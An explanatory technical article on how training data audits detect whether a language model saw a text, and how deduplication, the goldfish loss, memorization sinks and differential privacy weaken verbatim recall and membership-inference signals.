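# Memorization Suppression in Language Model Pretraining and Its Effect on Training Data Audits

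## What training data audits look for in a model

A training data audit is an attempt to find out whether a language model was trained on a particular text or collection of texts. Authors who suspect a developer of using their books run such audits or hire people to run them. Researchers who build benchmarks want to know whether a model was trained on the test questions. Developers often keep their training data secret, so auditors look for traces of it in the model. The most direct trace is verbatim recall, in which the model is given the opening of a passage and produces the rest word for word. Developers can reduce verbatim recall in several ways, and it isn't obvious how much an auditor can still find out after they do.

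*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of individual books Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce verbatim. One was *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was among the authors who sued Meta. The novel is in Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train the model. The researchers moved through the novel ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.38% of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the same test on the same model gave 90.89%.

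Both books were in the training data. An outsider who failed to make the model recite *Sandman Slim* would be wrong to conclude that Meta had never used it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the text was absent from training. A model doesn't memorize everything it trains on, and some of what it does memorize can't be extracted.

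### Per-token loss

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the developer's software feeds the model real text and adjusts its weights (its internal numbers) to slightly raise p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is −ln p. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The average loss over a passage is its per-token loss. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to that average. Measuring per-token loss takes one pass of the text through the model, with no text generation.

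A model predicts a passage mostly from general knowledge of grammar, style and which names have already come up. But each time the passage appears in training, the update also raises the probability of those exact tokens in that exact context. The passage therefore ends up with a lower loss than an equally predictable text that the model never saw.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured memorization by inserting passages into pretraining data and randomly choosing how many times each appeared, from zero to 256. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to produce a statistically significant difference in loss, but their test of verbatim recall detected a difference only at 16 copies or more. The same number of copies left a weaker trace on nearly all their tasks when the corpus was five times as large.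 When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end.

A model can have low loss on a passage and still be very unlikely to recite it, mostly because it has to get every token right in a row. The chance of recital is the product of all the token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9, the chance is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. If each has probability 0.5, the per-token loss is 0.69 and the chance of recital is about 9 × 10^−16. Suppose similar passages that the model never saw in training average 0.4 per token, a loss of 0.92. Over 50 tokens, the seen passage is then about 70,000 times as probable as an unseen one. If unseen passages don't vary too much among themselves, that is good evidence that the model was trained on the passage, even though it will almost certainly never recite it.

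These made-up numbers are close to real ones. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues paired books from Books3 with later books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. After they removed old quotations, the most probable 50-token stretch of an unseen book had a probability between 10^−27 and 10^−21, depending on the pair, or between 0.29 and 0.38 per token. They used this probability as the threshold for the older book in the pair, and counted any stretch above it as memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out within 100,000 attempts. The thriller *Killer Instinct*, also in Books3, had just one stretch above its threshold. So this test can also find almost nothing from a book the developer trained on.

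Average loss also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across tokens. Suppose one passage has 50 tokens at probability 0.862 each, and another has 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.001. Both have a per-token loss of about 0.15, and random sampling would produce either in full about six times in 10,000 tries. But many recall tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with its most probable token. Greedy decoding reproduces the first passage exactly but gets the same token of the second wrong every time. The goldfish loss, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss, is meant to create gaps like the one in the second passage.

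### Four kinds of trace

Verbatim recall is the easiest evidence to explain to a judge or a journalist, but it is also easy to read too much into. Short matches are weak evidence because a good model can guess them. In the 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data, compared with 1.84% for newer passages it had not seen. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Verbatim recall also doesn't show which file the model learned a text from. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole in-copyright books, yet it could recite bits of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those bits were quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, both widely available online.

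A second trace is lower loss on a text than expected from a model that had never seen it. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the expected loss, since boilerplate and clichés have low loss in any decent model. The auditor can estimate it from comparable unseen texts or from reference models trained with or without the text. Membership inference, the statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, uses this trace. For a whole book, the auditor scores many passages and combines the scores. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, point out that the signal may be in only a few passages, so a plain average can hide it.

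Canaries are distinctive texts that a data owner plants in their data before a developer collects it. The owner can then look for either trace, by prompting the model with the start of a canary to see whether it produces the rest, or by comparing the model's loss on the canary with its loss on similar strings that stayed private. This comparison is cleaner than most because the owner knows exactly which strings were planted.

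Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in training data, and the trace that matters for it is better answers on seen questions. A model can benefit from having seen a question without reciting it. In the *Hubble* experiments, inserting a test question once was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA) in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy mostly did not change on questions from the same benchmarks that Wei and colleagues had held back. Auditors also use the first two traces to detect contamination, by asking a model to complete a test question or by checking its loss on the question's wording.

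Data attribution tries to identify which training texts influenced an output, using gradients or training records. The gradient of a text is the direction in which the weights would have to move to lower the loss on it. If a candidate training text and an output have similar gradients, training on the text would have made the output more likely, which is a reason to suspect influence. Training records are the corpus, the code, the data order and the saved intermediate versions of the model. They are the only trace discussed here that doesn't depend on what the model memorized. For example, *Killer Instinct* has almost no detectable effect on Llama's probabilities, but anyone with the data files could find it with a text search.

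### Members, non-members and error rates

A member is a text that was in the training data, and a non-member is a comparable text that was not. If all the members are old and all the non-members are new, a test can score well just by separating texts by date. Non-members also should not have near-copies in the training data. For example, a novel held out of one dataset is not a useful non-member if the model was trained on a pirated copy with different punctuation.

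A membership test gives each text a score. Suppose four members score 9, 7, 5 and 2, and four non-members score 6, 4, 3 and 1. Of the 16 possible pairs of one member and one non-member, the member has the higher score in 12. The AUC is this share, 12/16 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but an auditor who accuses someone has to pick one. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of members a test catches while wrongly flagging no more than a set share of non-members. In the example, if one non-member in four may be flagged, the cut-off can be just above 4, and the test catches three of the four members. If no false alarms are allowed, the cut-off has to be above 6, and the test catches two. Real audits need a low false positive rate, because even a 5% rate would wrongly flag about 500 of 10,000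 novels that a developer never used.

Measured AUCs are often modest. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and attacked them with one of the strongest known tests, using 128 reference models at a time. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. A simpler test based on loss alone is close to useless for a text that appears once in a large corpus, but can be nearly perfect for one repeated many times. In the largest *Hubble* model, its AUC was 0.539 for book passages inserted once, 0.732 for 16 copies and 0.996 for 64.

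The work by Hayes and colleagues is also good evidence that recall and loss are separate traces. Of the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. The model had a negligible chance of generating any of those 713 in a given attempt. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once.

### What the auditor can get at

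Which traces an auditor can use depends on access, and four levels of it matter here.

| Access level | What the auditor has | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text output only | Replies to prompts | Verbatim recall, answers to test questions |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in a text of the auditor's choosing | Loss, and so standard membership inference |
| Weights | The model itself, on the auditor's own machines | Gradients, unlimited queries |
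| Weights plus data and training code | The corpus and the means to repeat the training | Direct search, matched reference models |

The literature usually distinguishes between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but it doesn't agree on where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts them in a separate category, "outside-the-box", and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) also treats information about training data as separate from access to the model. This distinction matters for training data audits because a model's weights can be public without a list of its training data, as Llama's are.

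Most users of the big commercial models are at the first level. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) note in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* that ChatGPT and Claude users typically see only text, which rules out most published membership tests. Token probabilities also seem to be getting harder to obtain. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

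An auditor can partly make up for this with more queries. In the word-level method, Niu and colleagues repeatedly ask the model for the next word and estimate the right word's probability from how often the model returns it or a word close to it in meaning. On three commercial models, they identified an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The test set comes from a family of benchmarks that sorts articles into members and non-members by date, so the true figure may well be lower.

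Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and privacy as reasons companies limit access. They also observe that even ordinary query access can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

### Why developers suppress recall

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that web corpora contain personal information and login credentials, which nobody should want a model to recite. In *Hubble*, if a person's biography had appeared 16 times in the smaller corpus, an attacker who already knew most of it could get the 8-billion-parameter model to supply the missing detail almost every time. Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers spend too much effort on memorization compared with other privacy risks, such as leaked chat logs and AI agents that pass on private files, but this is not a reason to let a model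 output passwords.

Copyright gives developers a second motive to suppress memorization. A model that reproduces a novel on request may infringe, and Cooper and colleagues explain in their 2025 study of books that a court could treat the model itself as an infringing copy and order its destruction. A developer who wants to avoid this may also want to make it harder for authors to prove their claims, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. The privacy case for suppression holds whatever the developer's motives. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, makes a model less likely to give out a stranger's phone number, but it also makes it harder for the stranger to find out that the number was in the data.

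## How recall is suppressed before and during training

How easily a model recites a passage depends heavily on how many copies of it were in the training data. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured this in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from Project Gutenberg, whose public-domain books stood in for copyrighted ones. They sorted 8,192-token passages from these books into groups of 500 and included each group's passages a set number of times, from 1 to 128.

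In the recall test, a model received the first 500 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 500 with greedy decoding. Its output was scored against the real continuation with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the real continuation. An exact match scores 1. Two unrelated book passages score about 0.18, because some common words appear in the same order by chance.

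The table gives their results for ordinary training. The last column is the larger model's perplexity on the real ending. A lower perplexity means the model gave the text a higher probability.

| Copies in training | Rouge-L, 1B model | Rouge-L, 8B model | Perplexity, 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.01 |

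With 128 copies of each passage, the 8-billion-parameter model recited nearly all of the text. Given a 50-token prompt, it produced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 passages. With eight copies, its Rouge-L score was barely above the score for unrelated text, but its perplexity was far lower than for passages with one copy. A developer who cut 128 copies to eight would therefore remove almost all of the recall in this test but leave a large difference in loss between these passages and those with one copy.

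Larger models needed fewer copies of a passage before they clearly recalled it, with recall starting at about 64 copies in the smallest model, 32 in the middle one and 16 in the largest. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might memorize a passage after two or three exposures. Three model sizes are little evidence for that extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, the developer of a large model would have to remove nearly every duplicate to prevent recall.

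### Deduplication

The simplest kind of deduplication compares whole documents and keeps one copy of each. It misses documents that differ only by a comma and paragraphs repeated across different documents.

Exact-substring deduplication removes repeated paragraphs. The software sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts copies of a paragraph next to each other, so the software only has to compare neighbours. The developer picks a minimum length, say 50 tokens, and deletes all but one copy of any repeated run at least that long. The minimum has to be fairly high, or the software would also delete ordinary phrases.

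Near-duplicate deduplication finds documents that differ only slightly, such as two scans of a novel with different scanning errors. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then computes what share of all the distinct runs in two documents occurs in both. If two articles have 900 runs in common and each has 50 of its own, the share is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A developer might delete one document from every pair above 80%. Comparing every pair in a web corpus would take far too long, so the software first reduces each document to a short list of numbers computed from its text. Similar documents are likely to have some of these numbers in common, and the software compares only documents that do.

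According to Xu and colleagues, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that deduplication substantially reduces memorization without hurting performance. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) then found that it also makes attacks that extract training data less successful.

Deduplication weakens the trace a text leaves in the model's loss, along with the model's recall of the text. In the Gutenberg study, the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 1.01 on passages with 128 copies and 16.1 on passages with one. The simple loss test in the *Hubble* experiments was nearly perfect on passages repeated many times but little better than guessing on passages that appeared once. A deduplicated text is still in the training data, but an auditor without access to the data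 files may find very little evidence of it. Deduplication can also delete text that a data owner repeated on purpose as a canary.

Deduplication leaves some repetition in the training data. Web pages often contain quoted, excerpted or reformatted text from other pages, and any similarity threshold will miss some of these copies. Developers also repeat data on purpose because good text is scarce. Each extra pass through a corpus exposes the model to every text in it again, no matter how carefully the developer removed duplicates.

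### The goldfish loss

A developer can also change what the model learns from each copy. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed the goldfish loss, which leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all N tokens of a text:

ordinary loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here x_i is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. The goldfish loss adds a mask G, which has a 1 for each token that counts and a 0 for each token that doesn't:

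goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ G_i × ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

|G| is the number of tokens that count. Suppose a text contains the words "the ferry left the harbour at noon", and the mask drops "harbour". The model still reads "harbour" and learns to predict "at" after it. But no update raises the probability of "harbour" after "the ferry left the" in this text. If someone later prompts the model with the start of the passage, it has to predict that word from whatever it learned elsewhere. If it produces "dock" instead, it continues from a sentence that was not in the text.

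Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy calculation. If a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives every token a probability p = 0.999, the chance that it recites 256 tokens in a row is 0.999^256, or 77.4%. If the goldfish loss instead excludes one token in three from the training loss (k = 3), and the model gives those tokens a probability q = 0.95 from general knowledge, the chance of reciting n tokens is p^(2n/3) × q^(n/3), which is 1.06% for 256 tokens. For 16 tokens, the chance is 98.4% with ordinary training and 75.3% with the goldfish loss. The effect compounds with length, so the method suppresses long recitations much more than short ones.

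The assumed q is high for real prose. Cooper and colleagues tested unseen books in 2026, and even the most predictable passages averaged a probability of less than 0.4 per token. With q = 0.35, the model in the toy calculation would reproduce 16 tokens 0.4% of the time.

Later models drop far fewer tokens, often only one in 50. A 500-token recital then contains about ten dropped tokens, and with q = 0.35 it would succeed about once in 59,000 attempts. A 50-token recital contains one on average, and more than a third of all 50-token stretches contain none. Cooper and colleagues used 50-token passages to test books, so a test of that length could in principle still succeed on a model that can't recite a full page.

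### Dropping the same tokens every time

If the dropped tokens are chosen at random each time a passage appears, the model can still learn the whole passage after seeing a few copies. With k = 4, the chance that a given token is dropped from all of five copies is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand, so the model is trained to predict practically every token.

The measured difference is smaller than this argument suggests. Hans and colleagues found that the random mask gave only slightly worse memorization scores for the same k. They treat the direction of the difference as expected, but its small size is harder to explain, because their test documents appeared 50 times and a random mask would have left almost no token untrained.

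Another simple option is to drop every fourth token, counting from the start of the training sequence. But if one copy of an article starts at position 0 and another at position 37, the mask drops different tokens in each, so the model is again trained on every token in the article.

The goldfish loss therefore uses a hashed mask. A hash function turns a run of tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software hashes the h tokens before each position, scales the result to between 0 and 1, and leaves the token at that position out of the loss if the result is below 1/k. The decision depends only on those h tokens, so if a hundred websites carry the same news agency story under different headlines, the software leaves out the same tokens in every copy, except possibly among the first h tokens after a point where the copies differ.

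The parameter k sets how much of the text to drop. A smaller k blocks recall more reliably but takes more tokens out of training. If h is too small, the software will always drop the same word from a common phrase. Hans and colleagues note that with h = 7, the model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power". They chose h = 13 because runs of 13 tokens are rare enough that developers already treat a shared one as a sign of contamination.

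If h is too large, the mask is fragile because one changed token, even an extra line break, changes the hash at each of the next h positions. The first tokens in a document also don't have a full window of h tokens before them. Hans and colleagues recommend cleaning up the text before hashing it, so that invisible differences such as non-breaking spaces don't alter the mask.

### The 2024 experiments

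Hans and colleagues first tried to make a model memorize as much as possible. They continued training Meta's pretrained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model could then recite 84 of the articles when trained with the ordinary loss, but none when trained with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

The goldfish model had still learned a great deal from the articles. Its longest in-order matches with them were about twice as long as those of a model that had never seen them. On BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, its output scored 75%, compared with 97% for ordinary training and 5% for the model that had not seen the articles. The authors conclude that a goldfish model may still leak paraphrases. A rights holder could show a court that the output closely paraphrases an article, but would not have a verbatim page as evidence.

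The second experiment was closer to normal pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, and mixed in 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each at random points. With k = 3 or k = 4, the models' Rouge-L scores on these passages mostly overlapped with those of a control model trained without them.

Hans and colleagues also tested whether the dropped tokens were what stopped the recitals. For the hashed mask with k = 4, 81.4% of recitals first went wrong at a dropped token, compared with the roughly 25% expected if errors fell at random. With k = 128, fewer than 1% of tokens were dropped from the loss, yet 40.8% of first errors still fell on one. This is good evidence that the method works as designed. It also means that many recitals stop at a gap in a passage the model has otherwise learned.

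An attacker can try to recover the dropped tokens with beam search, which keeps many partial continuations at once instead of committing to the most probable next token. If one of them contains the right dropped token, the tokens after it become highly probable, and that continuation rises to the top of the ranking. Hans and colleagues ran this search with 30 continuations at a time. The model with k = 3 still resisted extraction, but the search's advantage over greedy decoding grew with the share of tokens kept in training. An auditor needs the openings of the passages and control over decoding to run this search. Hans and colleagues also report that membership inference still works on goldfish models, with somewhat lower accuracy.

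The goldfish models lost little general ability, showing no systematic difference from ordinary models on a set of standard benchmarks. Adding the Wikipedia passages raised their scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, as much as it raised the ordinary model's score, so the goldfish models learned what was in the text.

Given the same amount of text, the goldfish models had slightly higher loss on new text than standard models, because fewer tokens counted toward their training loss. The gap closed when both kinds of model trained on the same number of counted tokens. With k = 4, a goldfish model has to read 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count, which is a third more text. With k = 50, it needs only about 2% more.

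Developers could avoid most of even this drawback by applying the loss selectively. Hans and colleagues suggest using it only late in training or only on high-risk sources. A model trained that way might reproduce web pages and software licences but not novels, and an outside auditor could easily conclude that the novels were not in its training data.

### The Gutenberg models

In their Gutenberg study, Xu and colleagues also tested the goldfish loss on longer texts and larger models. They chose k = 50 and h = 50 after tuning on an extreme case, models trained only on 10,000 book passages. These settings drop 2% of tokens, compared with 25% or more in the main 2024 tests. They then trained goldfish versions of their three models on the 83-billion-token mix.

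After training on 128 copies of each passage, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had a Rouge-L above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish scores were still well above the 0.18 of unrelated text, and they rose slowly with model size and the number of copies. Even so, dropping one token in 50 was enough to stop the model from reproducing pages.

The goldfish models again performed about as well overall as the ordinary ones. The 8-billion-parameter goldfish model had a perplexity of 12.44 on Wikipedia text, slightly better than the ordinary model's 13.15, and it scored higher on most benchmarks. The smallest goldfish model had a slightly worse perplexity than its ordinary counterpart, 18.96 against 18.71. Xu and colleagues call the largest model's result exciting and suggest that suppression may improve ability. But there was only one model of each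 kind at each size, so the differences could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that dropping 2% of tokens does very little harm to performance.

### Apertus

The largest published use of the goldfish loss is in Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the first two, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both trained on 15 trillion tokens with k = 50 and h = 50, which took about 0.3 trillion tokens out of the loss. (One passage of their report describes the mask as random for each batch, but the algorithm they publish is a fixed hash.)

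The team planted Gutenberg passages in the data, with 1 to 128 copies of each, and tested them the way Xu and colleagues did. Rouge-L stayed near 0.18 throughout. For the 70-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, it was 0.178 on passages the model had never seen and 0.188 on passages with 128 copies. Prompts of up to 5,000 tokens made no difference. Greedy decoding often made the model loop, which could have hidden some recall, so the team repeated the test with random sampling. The output became as varied as normal prose, but the scores stayed the same.

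The goldfish loss may not fully explain the low recall. With one token in 50 missing, a model that had memorized everything else should reproduce about 50 tokens before reaching the first gap. The longest exact match in the 70-billion-parameter model's output averaged six or seven tokens for passages with 128 copies, and about five for unseen passages. The model therefore had not memorized the text between the gaps either.

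One possible reason is dilution, since the 128 copies were spread over 83 billion tokens in the Gutenberg study but over trillions in Apertus. The *Hubble* experiments found weaker traces when the same number of copies was spread over a larger corpus. The Apertus team had no model of the same size trained with the ordinary loss for comparison, because training one would have cost as much as the original. The Apertus results are therefore evidence that a large model trained with the goldfish loss recites very little, but the smaller Gutenberg models are better evidence of what the loss itself does.

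Training on a book still changed the model's output, even though its continuations did not match the text. With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model used more varied tokens when it continued passages it had seen 128 times (0.313 distinct tokens per token of output) than when it continued unseen ones (0.229).

Suppression failed on 22 of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, which had a Rouge-L of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web in slightly different forms. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the failures to the mask. Their Gutenberg copies have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so every window of 50 tokens contains at least two. A web copy with line breaks in other places gets different hashes, and so a different mask. If the two masks are unrelated, only one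 token in 2,500 is masked in both copies. A window of 13 tokens would fit between the line breaks about 40% of the time, so the 50-token window made this problem worse. The number of web copies must have contributed too, since famous works probably appeared far more than 128 times.

Near-copies are also a weakness of deduplication. Both methods work best on a text that exists in one standard version and worst on one that circulates in hundreds of variants. A model that can still quote *Hamlet* will probably not recite a little-known novel that is in its training data as a single pirated file. Yet the novelist is far more likely to need a recitation as evidence, and *Hamlet* is so widespread that reciting it is almost no evidence of which files a developer used.

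*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of the first models and adds images and audio. It still uses the goldfish loss with the same settings, and also drops image and audio tokens in the stage where the models learn to predict them. The report's evaluation chapter has no section on memorization, so the recall figures for the family still come from the first release.

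### Moving a text away from the start

The Gutenberg study also found a way to suppress recall by rearranging the data. With ordinary training, models recited best when the prompt came from the very beginning of a training sequence. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even a little later. The models seem to have relied on the first tokens of a sequence as a cue for the rest.

The researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with text from other books, picked at random, so that the repeated part never came first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered Rouge-L after 128 copies from 0.965 to 0.181, the level of unrelated text. Recall stayed flat as the number of copies increased, but perplexity on the real text kept improving, from 82.2 for one copy to 12.8 for eight and 3.6 for 128.

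The prompts in this test came only from the repeated part. An auditor might recover more text by putting 4,000 tokens of filler before the prompt, so that the passage appears at the same position as in training. The ordinary result also matters for audits, because an auditor usually doesn't know where a developer's software cut a book into sequences, and a prompt from the middle of a sequence can fail on text that the model would recite if prompted from the start of the sequence.

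### Memorization sinks

A different approach lets the model memorize but controls where it stores what it memorizes. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) set aside some of a model's neurons (the small units that make up its layers) to store what is specific to individual texts. The developer switches these neurons off after training.

A more direct scheme, tried first, let repeated texts update only the memorization neurons and all other texts update only the general neurons. It failed in two ways. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts, which may be some of the best data, so the model got worse at predicting new text. The two groups of neurons also came to depend on each other during training, so switching one group off damaged the model further.

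Memorization sinks avoid the first problem by letting every text update the shared neurons. Each text also has an identifier that activates its own set of sink neurons whenever the text appears, and these stay off during training on other texts. The shared neurons retain what helps predict many texts, because many texts reinforce it. Details peculiar to one text tend to fade from the shared neurons as updates from other texts overwrite them, but they build up in that text's sink neurons, where nothing overwrites them. The next time the text appears, the sink neurons already predict it well, so training pushes the shared neurons less to memorize it again.

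Ghosal and colleagues tested this by training models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text plus repeated children's stories. With ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on stories the model had not seen. When a model was trained with sinks, switching off the sink neurons closed more than half of that gap. With those neurons off, the model predicted new text as well as an ordinarily trained one did, and significantly better than one trained on deduplicated data. In this setup, removing the repeats lost something useful that training with sinks kept.

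An auditor could still easily identify repeated stories with a loss test if only half of the gap in loss between them and unseen stories were closed. Suppose unseen stories have a loss of 2 and repeated ones a loss of 0.01. Closing half of the gap would raise the loss on the repeated stories to about 1, still well below 2.

The method also requires the developer to give all copies of a text the same identifier, so near-copies cause the same problem as they do in deduplication. Ghosal and colleagues found little harm when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong. Their work is a proof of concept on fairly small models. If a developer did adopt the method, the full model with its sinks switched on would be very useful to an auditor, since it would still contain the memorized text. Users of a version without the sinks could not recover that text.

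### Differential privacy

The methods described so far all target what a model can recite, and none comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record in the training data can change the model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare exceptions. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. In practice, the training software limits the size of each record's update and adds random noise to the total.

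Differential privacy limits the loss trace as well as recall, because its guarantee covers any result computed from the model, including an auditor's test. With ε = 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 2.7% of members. This limit applies to any audit of the finished model, even one with full access to the weights. The goldfish loss sets no such limit, because the model still trains on most of a text's tokens.

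Hans and colleagues note that differential privacy can make a model less useful and takes a lot of computation, especially for large language models. They also point out that it fails for a document that appears many times, where the goldfish loss has an advantage. The guarantee covers one record and weakens with every copy. If a document appears 50 times and ε is 1 for each copy, the limit on its total effect is a factor of e^50, which is no limit in practice.

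A similar problem arises with long texts. Training software usually cuts a book into sequences, and the guarantee may apply to each sequence separately. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes about 25 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so its author could combine weak evidence from all of them, even if no single sequence were conclusive.

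## Membership inference when the model does not recite

A model that trained on a text only once, or with some of its tokens left out of the loss, should still have a somewhat lower loss on that text than if it had never seen it. The auditor can measure the actual loss but has to estimate what the loss would have been without training on the text, and the test result depends heavily on that estimate. When Hans and colleagues ran membership tests on their goldfish models, a score that ignored how predictable each text was nearly stopped working, but one with a crude correction for predictability still identified most members.

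### Three membership scores

The loss score is the average loss over the N tokens of a text x:

L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

The auditor picks a cut-off and flags every text with a loss below it, but the same cut-off has to work for all texts. A table of football results has a low loss in any decent model, while a page of experimental poetry can have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) notes that most scores of this kind are better at identifying non-members than members, because they don't reliably distinguish an easy non-member from a hard member.

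The zlib score corrects for difficulty with zlib, an ordinary file compression program:

zlib score = L(x) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the size of the compressed text in bytes. A repetitive text compresses well, so its Z is small and its score goes up, which counts against membership. The comparison makes most sense for texts of about the same length. The correction is crude because zlib only exploits repetition within the text. It doesn't account for text that is easy for a model because it appears in many places, such as the opening of the US Constitution, which thousands of web pages quote.

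The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates difficulty with other language models. The auditor trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the text and half without, and records each model's loss on it. The auditor then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the text (p_in) and another to the losses of those that didn't (p_out). The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's loss:

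LiRA score = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x))

Suppose reference models trained on the text have an average loss of 2.40 on it, those trained without it average 2.50, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.42, the score is about 3.3, meaning this loss is about 3.3 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not. On a more predictable text, the same loss might be evidence against membership. An auditor who can only train models without the text can use the p_out curve alone to check whether the target's loss is unusually low for a model not trained on it.

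### How well the tests work without suppression

Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA in conditions that strongly favoured the auditor. They knew the target model's architecture and training setup, and trained 128 reference models to match. Each model was trained on a random half of the same pool of web pages, so members and non-members came from the same source.

With one pass through the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.689 for one with 302 million. It fell to 0.547 for a model with 489 million and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size and don't have a firm explanation for the drop.

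The test worked better when the model had trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, the test's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. In a separate run with a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

An auditor usually needs to know whether a particular text was in the training data, and LiRA's results for individual texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance that LiRA would identify them was close to one half, and training on the same data in a different order could reverse the result. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to identify.

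For a text that appears once in a modern pretraining corpus, an AUC of 0.7 is probably optimistic. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the *Hubble* experiments found weaker traces in larger corpora. But Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when they kept the amount of data fixed. Hardly anyone outside the largest developers could train 128 reference models with 70 billion parameters each, so most auditors will have to use scores that require less compute.

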